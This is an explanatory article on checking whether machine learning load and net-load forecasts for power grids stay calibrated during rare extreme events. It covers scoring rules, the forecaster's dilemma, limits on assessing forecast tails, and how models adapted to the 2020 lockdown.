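# Checking whether machine learning forecasts for the power grid stay calibrated in rare extreme events

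## Grid forecasts and what it means for one to be calibrated

An electricity system operator keeps production and consumption on a power grid equal from moment to moment. Large power stations can take many hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones will run. They base that decision on forecasts of wind and solar output and of load, the electricity demand on the grid at a given time, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Machine learning models, which fit their own rules to past data, now produce a growing share of these forecasts. Such a model can be accurate on nearly every day of the year and still fail in the rare freeze or heatwave that does the most harm. The best-known example of that harm is the February 2021 freeze in Texas, which led to load shedding (deliberately cutting off customers to keep a grid from collapsing) and left millions of people without power.

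A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When it gives a 5% chance that demand will exceed the level an operator has prepared for, demand should exceed that level about one time in twenty. This is fairly easy to check over a whole year but much harder to check for freezes, because there are so few of them.

### From the weather to the choice of plants

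A day-ahead forecast, which covers each hour of the next day, starts with the weather. PJM, which operates the grid for 13 US states and Washington DC, feeds a weighted average of three vendors' weather forecasts into a set of load models (PJM, 2023). Some of the models are neural networks, which are layered functions with weights fitted to past data, and others search the records for similar days. Dispatchers then adjust the result by hand throughout their shift.

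Errors in the weather forecast carry over into the load forecast, and their effect depends on the temperature. On hot days, PJM's load changes by about 2,600 MW per degree Fahrenheit, compared with about 400 MW in the flattest part of its temperature curve. A weather forecast that is three degrees too cool on a hot afternoon therefore makes the load forecast about 7,800 MW too low, even if the load model itself is accurate.

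The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's load, runs one load model on several weather forecasts. *Board Education* (Woodfin and Billo, 2024) lists four global weather models and three vendor forecasts among the inputs. One version of the day-ahead load forecast uses the most extreme weather forecast for each zone of the state. This gives the control room a bad case to consider, but not the probability of that case. ERCOT also publishes a monthly "backcast", for which it reruns its current models on the actual weather, so the remaining error comes from the load model.

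Other models turn the weather forecasts into expected wind and solar output. Load minus that output is the net load, which all other plants must supply. Errors in the load, wind and solar forecasts can add up in the net load forecast. In an invented example, the forecast for a winter afternoon is 60,000 MW of load, 12,000 MW of wind and 3,000 MW of solar, which leaves 45,000 MW of net load. If load is 2,000 MW (about 3%) above forecast and wind is 3,000 MW below, net load is 50,000 MW, or 11% above forecast. Cold, still weather can cause both errors at once.

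The forecast then goes into unit commitment, the calculation that picks which plants to start at the lowest cost without overloading the lines. *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting* (2026) explains that US operators' commitment and dispatch programs rely directly on load forecasts. The requirement for reserves (generating capacity held ready in case demand is higher or supply is lower than forecast) grows with the expected forecast error. Wu, Walter and Giacomoni (2024), in *Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, report that PJM's day-ahead market closes at 11:00 and a reliability assessment and commitment run follows at 18:00. The market clears on the load that buyers bid for, not on PJM's forecast, so the forecast matters most in the evening run.

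When a demand forecast is too high, the operator pays plants to start and stand by unnecessarily. When it is too low, the operator has to buy whatever can still start in time, then draw on reserves, and in the worst case shed load. *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting*, a project report from Great Britain's operator at the time, National Grid ESO, uses the terms "overholding" and "underholding" for keeping too much or too little reserve. According to the *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025) of its successor, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), setting reserves from probabilistic forecasts could cut the average holding by 400 MW and save about £2.5 million a month, while also reducing the number of periods with too little reserve. That saving is a little over 1% of the £203 million in balancing costs that NESO (2026) reported for February 2026. Better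 forecasts therefore save a modest amount on ordinary days, but a failure in a freeze costs far more.

### The models operators use now

Grid operators have long used neural networks to forecast load. Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, reports that ISO New England has used one for more than 20 years, with an error goal of 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August. In 2024, Woodfin and Billo described ERCOT's main load forecast as also based on neural networks and linear regression.

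The newer tools mostly forecast quantities that barely existed a decade ago. ERCOT's August 2025 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, describes two forecasting tools in service, one for the energy held in the grid's batteries and one for the consumption of large flexible loads. Butler (2025), in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, identifies these loads as mostly cryptocurrency mines. Each tool averages the output of seven models, six built from decision trees (chains of if-then splits on the inputs) and one a support vector regression. For some extreme weather, ERCOT adds a forecast from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences.

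ERCOT retrains the models at the start of each day on the past 240 hours of data. This ten-day window lets them follow fast changes in miners' behavior, but on the first day of a freeze the training data will usually contain no freeze, and a decision tree cannot predict values outside the range it learned from. The white paper's error figures come from a typical week, so they do not show how well the tools work in a freeze. Even in that week, the average error for large flexible loads was 6.6% overall and 16%, or about 449 MW, in the three evening hours. Solar output fades during those hours, and Butler notes that tight supply and price spikes can lead miners to cut back sharply.

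The white paper also describes, only as a possibility, a model that would recognise weather patterns in which the net load forecast is likely to be wrong and warn operators. ERCOT says the obstacles to wider use include incomplete and scattered data, a shortage of staff trained in machine learning, and the difficulty of explaining what a model has done. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, found much the same among utilities in October 2026, where outputs that are uneven or that nobody can audit hold back deployment.

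PJM has tested newer methods against its production forecast. Wu and colleagues trained four kinds of model on seven years of history and tested them from April 2023 to May 2024. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, performed best. Across the whole region, its root mean squared error, a typical error size that gives large misses extra weight, was 1,267 and 1,523 MW in two comparisons, compared with 1,835 and 1,909 MW for the production forecast. It improved the forecasts for every large zone except Dominion in Virginia, where new data centres were pushing load upward and the team had to add a second model to correct the bias.

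All of these forecasts give one number per hour. Operators that want probabilities have mostly started with reserves. The California operator, CAISO, sizes its day-ahead "imbalance reserves" by quantile regression, a method that fits a chosen percentile of the outcome instead of its average. CAISO's *Recreating Mosaic Requirement for Imbalance Reserves With Data Available in OASIS* (2025) describes two stages, first for load, wind and solar separately and then for net load. Australia's operator ties reserves more closely to its model. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), a note from a meeting of six system operators, describes a machine-learned uncertainty estimate that overrides the traditional reserve rule when it shows more uncertainty than the rule allows for. In Britain, where forecasts have mostly been single numbers, NESO promised in *Forecasting Stakeholder Focus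 Group* (2026) to publish probabilistic ones over the following year.

### Forecasts as probabilities, and how to score them

A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible outcome instead of one number. Its usual form is a function F, where Y is the load that will occur:

F(x) = P(Y ≤ x)

As a running example with invented numbers, suppose the load forecast for 18:00 tomorrow is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 50,000 MW and a standard deviation of 2,000 MW. Then F(50,000) = 0.5, meaning load is as likely to fall below 50,000 MW as above it.

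A quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability τ:

F(q_τ) = τ

Here the 95% quantile is 53,290 MW and the 5% quantile is 46,710 MW. Between them lies a 90% interval. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. Over n forecasts with lower ends l and upper ends u,

coverage = (number of forecasts with l ≤ y ≤ u) / n

where y is the load observed. If 329 of 365 daily peaks fall inside their 90% intervals, coverage is 90.1%.

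Coverage looks at two points of the distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) uses all of it, by recording the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome:

Z = F(y)

If load turns out to be 53,000 MW, Z is 0.93. Over many days, a calibrated forecast produces values of Z spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 36 or 37 days a year should fall in each tenth of the range. Too many values near both 0 and 1 mean that the forecast distributions are too narrow. If the excess is only near 1, load tends to be higher than forecast.

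Pinball loss scores a single quantile forecast q:

loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

For the 95% quantile of 53,290 MW, a load 1,000 MW above it incurs a penalty of 950 and a load 1,000 MW below it incurs a penalty of 50. The operator faces a similar imbalance. If a missing megawatt costs 19 times as much as an unneeded one, the cheapest level to prepare for is the 95% quantile, so choosing a percentile implies a cost ratio. In a published webinar answer, the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2024) puts California's upward and downward requirements at the 97.5 and 2.5 percentiles of net load forecast error, which by this reasoning values a shortfall at 39 times a surplus. California's market monitor has since supported a lower percentile. CAISO DMM's *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* recommends being ready to go below the 90th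 percentile, where the ratio is 9 to 1, if early market results prove inefficient. The fixed ratio is a simplification, since the first megawatts of a shortfall mean an expensive purchase and the last ones mean blackouts.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below the observed load and 1 from there upward, which is the distribution a forecaster with perfect foresight would have issued. The integral measures the gap between the two curves in megawatts and equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles. In the running example, the CRPS is about 467 MW if the outcome is 50,000 MW and about 1,989 MW if it is 53,000 MW. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecast of 50,000 MW scores 3,000 MW when the outcome is 53,000 MW. Pinball loss and CRPS are both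 proper scoring rules, which means that, on average, forecasters get their best score by stating what they believe.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecast that gave the same distribution for every January evening, based on all past January evenings, could be well calibrated over the years but would give the control room no information specific to tomorrow. A useful forecast also needs sharpness, which is the narrowness of its distribution and depends only on the forecast. The 90% interval in the running example is 6,580 MW wide. Halving the standard deviation would narrow it to 3,290 MW, which would be an improvement only if coverage stayed at 90%. CRPS reflects both calibration and sharpness in one number, so a good CRPS cannot show which of them a forecast has.

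### A calibrated year with ten bad days

Forecasts can be faulty even when their PIT values are spread perfectly evenly. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, give the example of an "unfocused" forecaster. Adapted to electricity load, this forecaster knows the right distribution, which has a standard deviation of 2,000 MW, but each day issues an equal mixture of that distribution and a copy shifted by 2,000 MW. A coin toss decides whether the shift is up or down. Every forecast is biased, but the upward and downward biases cancel, so the PIT values spread evenly and all central intervals have correct coverage.

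Errors that cancel at random are harmless because they can't systematically mislead anyone, but errors that depend on cold weather can. The following invented numbers describe a year of 90% intervals for daily peak load, with the coldest days picked using the temperature forecast issued the day before.

| Days (invented data) | Number | Inside the 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 365 | 329 | 90.1% |
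| Ten coldest days | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All other days | 355 | 327 | 92.1% |

An annual report on this forecast would show coverage almost exactly on target, because intervals that are slightly too wide on 355 days offset eight misses in ten when the grid is under the most strain.

Eight misses in ten days are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they appear, because cold days come in runs. If each day independently had a 10% chance of a miss, eight or more misses would happen by chance less than once in two million such years. But all ten days might belong to two cold spells, and one bad weather forecast can cause misses on several days, so the evidence is closer to two independent events than to ten. Milder failures are even harder to establish. Even if the days were independent, a calibrated forecast would miss three or more out of ten about 7% of the time.

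*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (Debnath and Mia, 2026) reports that, on real data, 90% intervals from a standard LSTM covered only 64.7% of outcomes in heatwaves and 67.2% in cold snaps. Coverage from the paper's own model, which widens its intervals when inputs look unfamiliar, stayed near 90% in both. The size of the LSTM's shortfall calls for some caution because the network was built to output single numbers, so its coverage depends on how the intervals were added.

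### Three different questions about extremes

"Does the forecast work in extremes?" can mean at least three things, and a forecast may pass one check while failing another.

The far tail of a forecast can be checked across all days by counting how often load exceeds the 99% quantile. Each day's forecast has its own 99% quantile, perhaps 38,000 MW in April and 68,000 MW in January, and load should exceed it on 1% of days, or three or four times a year. The check counts all days, most of them mild, so a forecast could pass with four exceedances in a year even if all four fell in one freeze. Many forecasts can't be checked this way because they don't include a quantile that high. Debnath and Mia's model, for example, outputs seven quantiles and stops at the 95% one, which leaves open how far above it load might go.

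Is the forecast right on days whose inputs are extreme? This check takes only days that looked unusual in advance, such as those with a forecast temperature below −10°C, and looks at the whole distribution on them, the middle as well as the tail. Allen and colleagues supply the general form. A forecast is calibrated with respect to some information if its PIT values remain evenly spread once that information is known:

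P(Z ≤ u | information) = u, for every u between 0 and 1

The invented forecast in the table fails this test when the information used is temperature. The test is perhaps the most practical of the checks for an operator, because the warning is available before the plants have to start.

After a disaster, people ask whether the forecast was right on days with extreme outcomes, such as load above 70,000 MW. These are not necessarily the days with extreme inputs. A bitterly cold Sunday may not set a load record because offices and factories are closed, while net load can reach a record on an unremarkable evening when the wind drops. A sound check compares how often load passes the threshold, and by how much, with the probabilities issued on all days, including those when load stayed below it. Looking only at errors on the record days is misleading, because even a perfect forecast will look too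 low on days chosen for their high load.

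## 2012 to 2019: average scores and the error of picking out extreme days

In the 2010s, researchers mostly ranked energy forecasts by their average score over every hour of a test period. This habit comes largely from the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions (GEFCom), which Tao Hong of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte ran with colleagues in 2012, 2014 and 2017. Such an average is a poor measure of how forecasts perform on extreme days, but scoring only those days is worse.

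### Three competitions

Contestants in the 2012 competition submitted one number for each hour. They forecast load in 20 zones of a US utility or the output of seven wind farms up to 48 hours ahead, and the organisers ranked them by root mean squared error.

In 2014 the organisers asked for quantiles instead, and added tracks for solar output and electricity prices. Hong, Pinson and colleagues (2016) counted participants from 61 countries. The load track had twelve weekly rounds. *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression for GEFCom2014* (2016), which describes a winning entry, reports that in each round contestants submitted 99 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for every hour of the following month. Forecasters cannot predict the date of a freeze a month ahead, so a good entry for January described the usual range of loads for that month. A control room needs a distribution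 for the next day, and the solar track was closer to that because contestants had weather forecasts for the three solar plants, as *Probabilistic Energy Forecasting using Quantile Regressions* (2019) explains.

The organisers scored each quantile by pinball loss and averaged over all N hours and all 99 quantiles:

average pinball loss = (1 / 99N) Σₜ Σ_τ loss(q_{t,τ}, yₜ)

For a year of hourly forecasts, this turns 867,240 penalties into one number. In the price track, the organisers computed each team's improvement over a benchmark in every round, then weighted each round by its number, so later rounds counted more (*Creating Probabilistic Forecasts from Arbitrary Deterministic Forecasts using Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) reproduces the procedure). This weighting favoured teams that improved along the way, but it did not reflect how costly an error would have been in each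 round.

The 2017 competition covered load at several levels of a network, and its qualifying round used data from ISO New England. Contestants submitted only nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, so they did not have to estimate how high load might go in the worst tenth of cases.

### What the average hides

Extreme quantiles barely affect the CRPS, which adds up the pinball loss over all quantiles. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) points out that this loss shrinks to zero as the quantile approaches 0% or 100%, and concludes that the CRPS is a poor indicator of performance in the tail.

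The running example, with its mean of 50,000 MW, shows how little the average score reflects errors in the upper tail. If the example's distribution is exactly right, the five highest of the 99 quantiles contribute about 1.2% of the expected loss. A second forecaster sets the 96% to 99% quantiles all equal to the 95% quantile, and so allows at most a 1% chance of a load above that level when the true chance is 5%. This forecaster's score is only 0.07% worse on average. Differences between serious competitors are far larger. In *Lasso estimation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016), the new model's average loss over twelve months was 6.4% lower than one benchmark's and 7.6% lower than another's.

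An average score gives rare hours as little weight as rare quantiles. In another invented example, model A has a CRPS of 500 MW in ordinary hours and 3,000 MW during a three-day freeze, while model B has 480 MW and 5,000 MW. Over the whole year, A averages 521 MW and B averages 517 MW. B therefore has the better average score, although it was much worse during the only three days when load shedding was possible.

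The average also doesn't show the order of the errors. Ten misses scattered over a year and ten in one week give the same score, but the second pattern is much more dangerous. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) describes a 1995 test by Kupiec that checks whether outcomes fall outside a forecast interval as often as expected, and later tests by Christoffersen that also check whether the misses cluster.

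Hong and Fan (2016), in *Probabilistic electric load forecasting*, a review of the field, called for more research on how to evaluate probabilistic load forecasts and on what they are worth to their users. Hong (2015) had released an early version to contestants as a guide at the start of the 2014 competition. Xie (2016), in *Probabilistic electric load forecasting*, a dissertation that Hong supervised, describes the three properties by which the review judges a measure. They are reliability (another word for calibration), sharpness, and resolution. Resolution means that the forecast's width should vary with the situation, for example by being wider in the daytime, when people are active, than at night. This property comes closest to what an operator needs in a freeze. But a forecast can vary its width sensibly between day and night all year and still be far too narrow in extreme cold, and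 none of the three properties, as Xie presents them, separates extreme days from the rest.

Some papers still relied on average scores after 2019. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) calls the pinball score the standard metric for quantile forecasts and sums it over 201 quantiles of load, wind and solar output. *A Behavior-Guided Online Probabilistic Forecasting Method for Electric vehicle Charging Loads* (2026) adds the coverage and width of 90% intervals, but also computes them over the whole test sample.

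### Mean percentage error and the objection to it

Grid operators themselves mostly use an even simpler average, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):

MAPE = (100% / n) Σ |yₜ − forecastₜ| / yₜ

Xie used mean absolute percentage error because it is simple, easy to interpret and common among load forecasters. Because it is a percentage, it also allows comparisons between small and large utilities. It breaks down when the actual value is near zero, which makes it useless for solar output at dusk, but the load of a whole system never comes close to zero.

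Alison Silverstein, a consultant who had worked for the Texas and federal energy regulators, objected to the measure on other grounds after a severe winter storm in December 2022. S&P Global (2023) quotes Silverstein as calling it "wholly inappropriate" because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". Silverstein added that the industry had no standard for forecast accuracy and should have one.

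A low average error can hide large misses on a few days. According to S&P Global, operators usually aim for an error of no more than 3%. An operator whose daily peak forecast is off by 2% on 355 days and by 9% on the other ten has a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 2.2%, which meets that target. MAPE also treats forecasts that are too high and too low the same, although a low forecast can lead to load shedding. Reporting the largest misses alongside the mean would do no harm, but choosing between forecasters by their results on the highest-load days would be unreliable.

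### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015; published in *Statistical Science* in 2017) explains why. Suppose that load at 18:00 on winter evenings follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60 GW and a standard deviation of 5 GW, and that no information available the day before could narrow it. A forecaster who issues this distribution every day is making a perfect forecast. Load will exceed 70 GW, two standard deviations above the mean, on about 2.3% of evenings.

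Suppose a reviewer collects only those evenings. The perfect forecast's central value of 60 GW was at least 10 GW too low on every one of them, and 11.9 GW too low on average. A rival who forecasts 75 GW every evening was off by an average of only 3.3 GW on the same evenings, and so looks much better. Over all evenings, however, the average error is 4 GW for the perfect forecast and 15 GW for the rival.

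The error comes from how the reviewer selects evenings. Each evening's load is the sum of a predictable part (here 60 GW) and an unpredictable part. By keeping only evenings above 70 GW, the reviewer keeps only those when the unpredictable part exceeded 10 GW, and then blames the forecaster for not predicting it. Selecting days by information available beforehand, such as the forecast temperature, avoids this error.

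Scoring only extreme days is misleading even when the forecast is a full distribution instead of one number. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a knowable signal and random noise. The signal accounts for a third of the variance and the noise for the rest. Their "perfect" forecaster knows the signal. The "unconditional" forecaster ignores it and always issues the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knows the signal but adds 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome to every forecast. Lower scores are better.

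| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all cases and the best on the highest 5%. (The last column belongs to the remedy, below.)

After such a selection, the CRPS no longer rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Keeping only some outcomes ranks forecasters in the same way as multiplying each score by a weight w(y) that is 1 for the outcomes kept and 0 for the rest. If the true density of the outcome is g, the forecast with the best expected score is then no longer g but

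f(y) = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(x) g(x) dx

In the example, this is the distribution of load given that load exceeds 70 GW, which has a median of 71.4 GW. A forecaster who knew the rules would issue it every evening, including the 97.7% of evenings when load stays below 70 GW. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that such a forecaster risks nothing by exaggerating, because nobody checks the forecast when the extreme event does not happen.

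The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that scored best over all quarters scored worse than a simpler one on the most extreme tenth of quarters. On that subset, all four models even seemed better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, although forecasting a year ahead is harder.

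How much this matters for a grid depends on how predictable the load is. In the simulations, the forecasts were still ranked correctly after selecting extreme days when the signal was strong and the noise small. The 60 GW example is noisy, with an average error of 4 GW, more than twice the operators' usual target of 3%, so the distortion should be milder for ordinary day-ahead load forecasts. It should be worse for forecasts several days out and for net load, which also includes the errors in wind and solar output. It is still reasonable to investigate a bad forecast after a storm, since finding a faulty input is useful regardless of the forecast's score.

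### Weighting the score instead of choosing the days

The remedy is to keep every day and put the emphasis inside the score. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed a threshold-weighted CRPS in 2011:

twCRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

This score differs from the ordinary CRPS only in its weight w(x), where x is the load level at which the score compares forecast and outcome. The weight does not depend on the load that occurred. If w(x) is 1 at or above a threshold r and 0 below it, only the part of the forecast above r affects the score, but every day is still scored.

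With r at 70 GW, a constant forecast of 75 GW still scores better than the perfect forecast on the rare evenings. If load reaches 73 GW, the constant forecast scores 2 GW and the perfect one 2.9 GW. But if load is only 62 GW, the constant forecast scores 5 GW for a false alarm, and the perfect forecast scores about 0.5 MW for the small probability it gave to loads above 70 GW. Averaged over all evenings, the perfect forecast scores 42 MW and the constant one nearly 5,000 MW. The last column of the table shows the same correction in the simulation, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of outcomes.

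Diks and colleagues, also in 2011, adapted the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Their censored likelihood score, with the same kind of threshold, is

−log f(y) if y ≥ r, and −log F(r) if y < r

On a day when load is below the threshold, the score depends only on the total probability the forecaster placed below it, while on a day above the threshold the exact load matters. A second version, the conditional likelihood score, ignores all days below the threshold and evaluates only the shape of the distribution above it. It therefore can't show whether a forecaster gets the frequency of extreme loads right, and an operator would need a separate check for that.

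These scores are safe to use, but they don't add information to the data. In the table, the threshold-weighted CRPS easily separates the extremist from the other forecasts but barely separates the perfect forecast from the unconditional one (0.018 against 0.019). Lerch and colleagues also examined the Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether the gap between two average scores is larger than chance would produce. With weighted scores, the test did not consistently detect the better forecast more often than with ordinary scores, even in a simulation the team had designed to favor weighted scores.

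A more worrying result concerns thresholds that no observation reaches. If load stays below r throughout the test period, the threshold-weighted CRPS reduces to

∫ᵣ^∞ (1 − F(x))² dx

which is smallest for the forecaster who put the least probability above r. Suppose an operator scores two models with a threshold of 75 GW over three mild winters in which load never passes 72 GW. The model that practically rules out 75 GW will win, whether or not it is right. When Lerch and colleagues drew 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution, raising the threshold made the tests favour the better forecast less and less often, and increasingly favour one with too light a tail. An operator should therefore set the threshold at a level that load passed several times in the test data, and in more than one cold spell.

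### What no proper score can establish

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved a limit that no choice of weight can remove. Let G be the true distribution of load and S̄(F, G) the expected score of a forecast F when load follows G. Two distributions are tail equivalent if they have the same upper limit, possibly infinite, and the ratio of the probabilities they give to loads above x settles at a positive, finite number as x approaches that limit. The theorem covers every proper score with finite expected values. As long as some distribution has a heavier tail than G, then for any gap ε > 0, however small, there is a forecast F_ε that is not tail equivalent to G and satisfies

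|S̄(F_ε, G) − S̄(G, G)| ≤ ε

The proof builds F_ε by mixing a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution H into the true distribution G. As λ shrinks, the expected score approaches its best value, but the tail of F_ε stays as heavy as H's, because far enough out even a tiny share of H outweighs everything G contributes.

The true distribution from before has a mean of 60 GW and a standard deviation of 5 GW. A forecast could, for example, give that distribution a weight of 0.999 and give the other 0.001 to a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 GW. This forecast overstates the probability of a load above 70 GW by 0.6%, but it makes a load above 80 GW 1.7 times as likely as it really is and a load above 90 GW about 1,400 times as likely. Its expected CRPS is less than 0.001 MW worse than the true distribution's, which is about 2,800 MW.

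Under a strictly proper score such as the CRPS, the true distribution still has the best expected score, and infinite data would be enough to identify it. But the theorem shows that forecasts with the wrong kind of tail can score arbitrarily close to the truth, so a near-perfect average score is no evidence about the tail. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same warning about a newer class of pretrained models.

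The mixture makes extreme loads too likely, but operators have more reason to fear a forecast that makes them too unlikely. The CRPS also barely penalizes that error. If a forecaster cuts the true distribution off at 75 GW, a level the load exceeds on one evening in 740, the expected CRPS rises by about 0.001 MW. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for this error, but only once a load above 75 GW has occurred.

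Most of an operator's decisions depend on how likely load is to exceed a particular level, such as the capacity available tomorrow, rather than on the limit in the theorem. A proper score can test that probability, and so can a simple count. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance of passing 70 GW every evening and the true chance is 2.3%, the forecaster would expect 11 such evenings in three years and see about 25. High quantiles can also be scored, using pinball loss. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that most users want these "less extreme" features. They include expected shortfall, the average outcome in the worst few percent of cases, which has no proper score of its own but can be scored together with the matching quantile.

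The amount of data limits the operator at such levels. The operator in the example would need about 2,200 evenings, or six years, to have a 95% chance of seeing load pass 75 GW at least once, and more if cold evenings come in runs. Over that time, the load also changes as people install heat pumps and companies build data centres.

The theorem matters most when someone extrapolates. A planner who wants the probability of 90 GW on a system that has never passed 75 GW must assume how quickly the probabilities fall above that level, and a good average score does not support that assumption. Allen and colleagues proved that a whole class of proper scores used together has the same weakness, so they built separate diagnostics for the tail.

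## 2020 and 2021: lockdown demand, detecting a change and adjusting to it

A forecast's past accuracy is a useful guide only if the coming days resemble the past ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now used on. The lockdowns of spring 2020 caused such a shift on many grids within a few weeks, and load models that had been accurate for years became less accurate. Researchers found ways to detect the change and adjust to it, and these worked fairly well, largely because the lockdowns lasted for months. Most of these methods would be too slow for a freeze, which may last only two days.

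### Unfamiliar inputs and changed relations

A load model learns from pairs of inputs x (such as temperature, hour, day of the week and recent load) and outcomes y (the load that followed). The probability of a pair has two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor is how common the inputs are, and the second is how load depends on them. If only the first changes, the model receives unfamiliar inputs, such as a forecast of −15°C in a region where the training data stop at −8°C. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If the second changes, familiar inputs come with a different load, which is often called concept drift. The lockdowns mostly caused concept drift. Temperatures were ordinary and Tuesday was still a working day in the calendar, but the offices were closed.

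An operator can spot unfamiliar inputs before the forecast fails, but can usually spot a changed relation between inputs and demand only once outcomes arrive. The remedies also differ, because after a lockdown begins, older data become misleading but new data arrive every hour. At −15°C, there may be no relevant data, so the model has to extrapolate.

A freeze can combine the two, because the cold is outside the training data and people may also heat their homes differently. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) similarly argues that electricity demand in general is subject to seasonal changes in the inputs, abrupt changes caused by weather, varying volatility and recurring regimes at once, while most correction methods target one kind of shift.

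### What the lockdown did to French load forecasts

EDF, the main French electricity supplier, forecasts load with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up smooth curves, one for each input or pair of inputs. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, trained such a model on data from 2012 to August 2019 and measured its mean absolute percentage error before and during the lockdown. They used observed temperatures, so weather forecast errors did not affect the results.

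| Model | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, not updated | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Past load only (ARIMA) | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| GAM with Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, with a break at the lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| GAM adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted combination of models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

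The ordinary model's error rose to about three and a half times its usual size. The ARIMA model, which extrapolates from past load alone, deteriorated much less, but its forecasts were already poor. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) also cites lockdown errors several times the typical size, as evidence that a low average error on held-out data is a poor guide to how a model will perform during structural breaks.

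At the start of the lockdown, all the models forecast too much load, which costs an operator less than forecasting too little. The lockdown therefore tested how quickly models adapt, but it did not test them for forecasting too little load, the error that matters most in a freeze.

The Kalman filter in the table treats the weights on the model's curves as quantities that drift over time, and corrects them after each outcome. In the simplest case, with a single coefficient θ for the general level of load, the correction is

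new θ = old θ + K × (actual load − forecast), where K = P / (P + σ²)

Here P is the variance of the uncertainty about θ, and σ² is the variance of ordinary noise. If the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1 GW and the noise one of 2 GW, K is 0.2, and a forecast that was 5 GW too high lowers the level by 1 GW. If the standard deviation of the uncertainty is 4 GW and the noise is unchanged, K is 0.8 and the same error lowers the level by 4 GW.

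Obst and colleagues manually increased the filter's uncertainty at the start of the lockdown. This "break" cut the first month's error from 3.66% to 2.73%, so a good part of the improvement depended on people knowing when the lockdown began. A filter cannot detect a break from the first day of large error, because that error may be noise.

Only one approach helped much from the first day. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the team applied the changes in the Italian model's coefficients to the French model, scaled for the size of the country. The adjusted model's root mean squared error on the first two days was 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the ordinary GAM and 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a break. The advantage faded when Italian load recovered faster than French load. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) instead added the same region's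 weekends from before the stay-at-home order to the training data, since people are at home on weekends too. Data from a colder region or an earlier decade might help in a similar way during a freeze, but neither study tested that.

The weighted combination also included a model that forecast every day as if it were a Saturday. Alone, this model had an error of 6.09% in the first month, but adding it to the others reduced the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because its forecasts were too low when theirs were too high.

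### The post-COVID forecasting competition

A competition in early 2021, which Farrokhabadi and colleagues described in 2022, tested such methods on fresh data. The organisers gave contestants hourly load and weather data from March 2017 onwards for an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 GW. Each day contestants received data up to 8:00 and forecast every hour of the next day, 16 to 40 hours ahead. The test ran for 30 days, from 18 January to 16 February, and the organisers ranked contestants by mean absolute error.

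*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning system, which was built from standard models trained on data up to the start of 2020. Kalman filters kept the models up to date, and a weighting scheme combined them according to their recent performance. Its error was 10.84 MW, or about 1% of average load.

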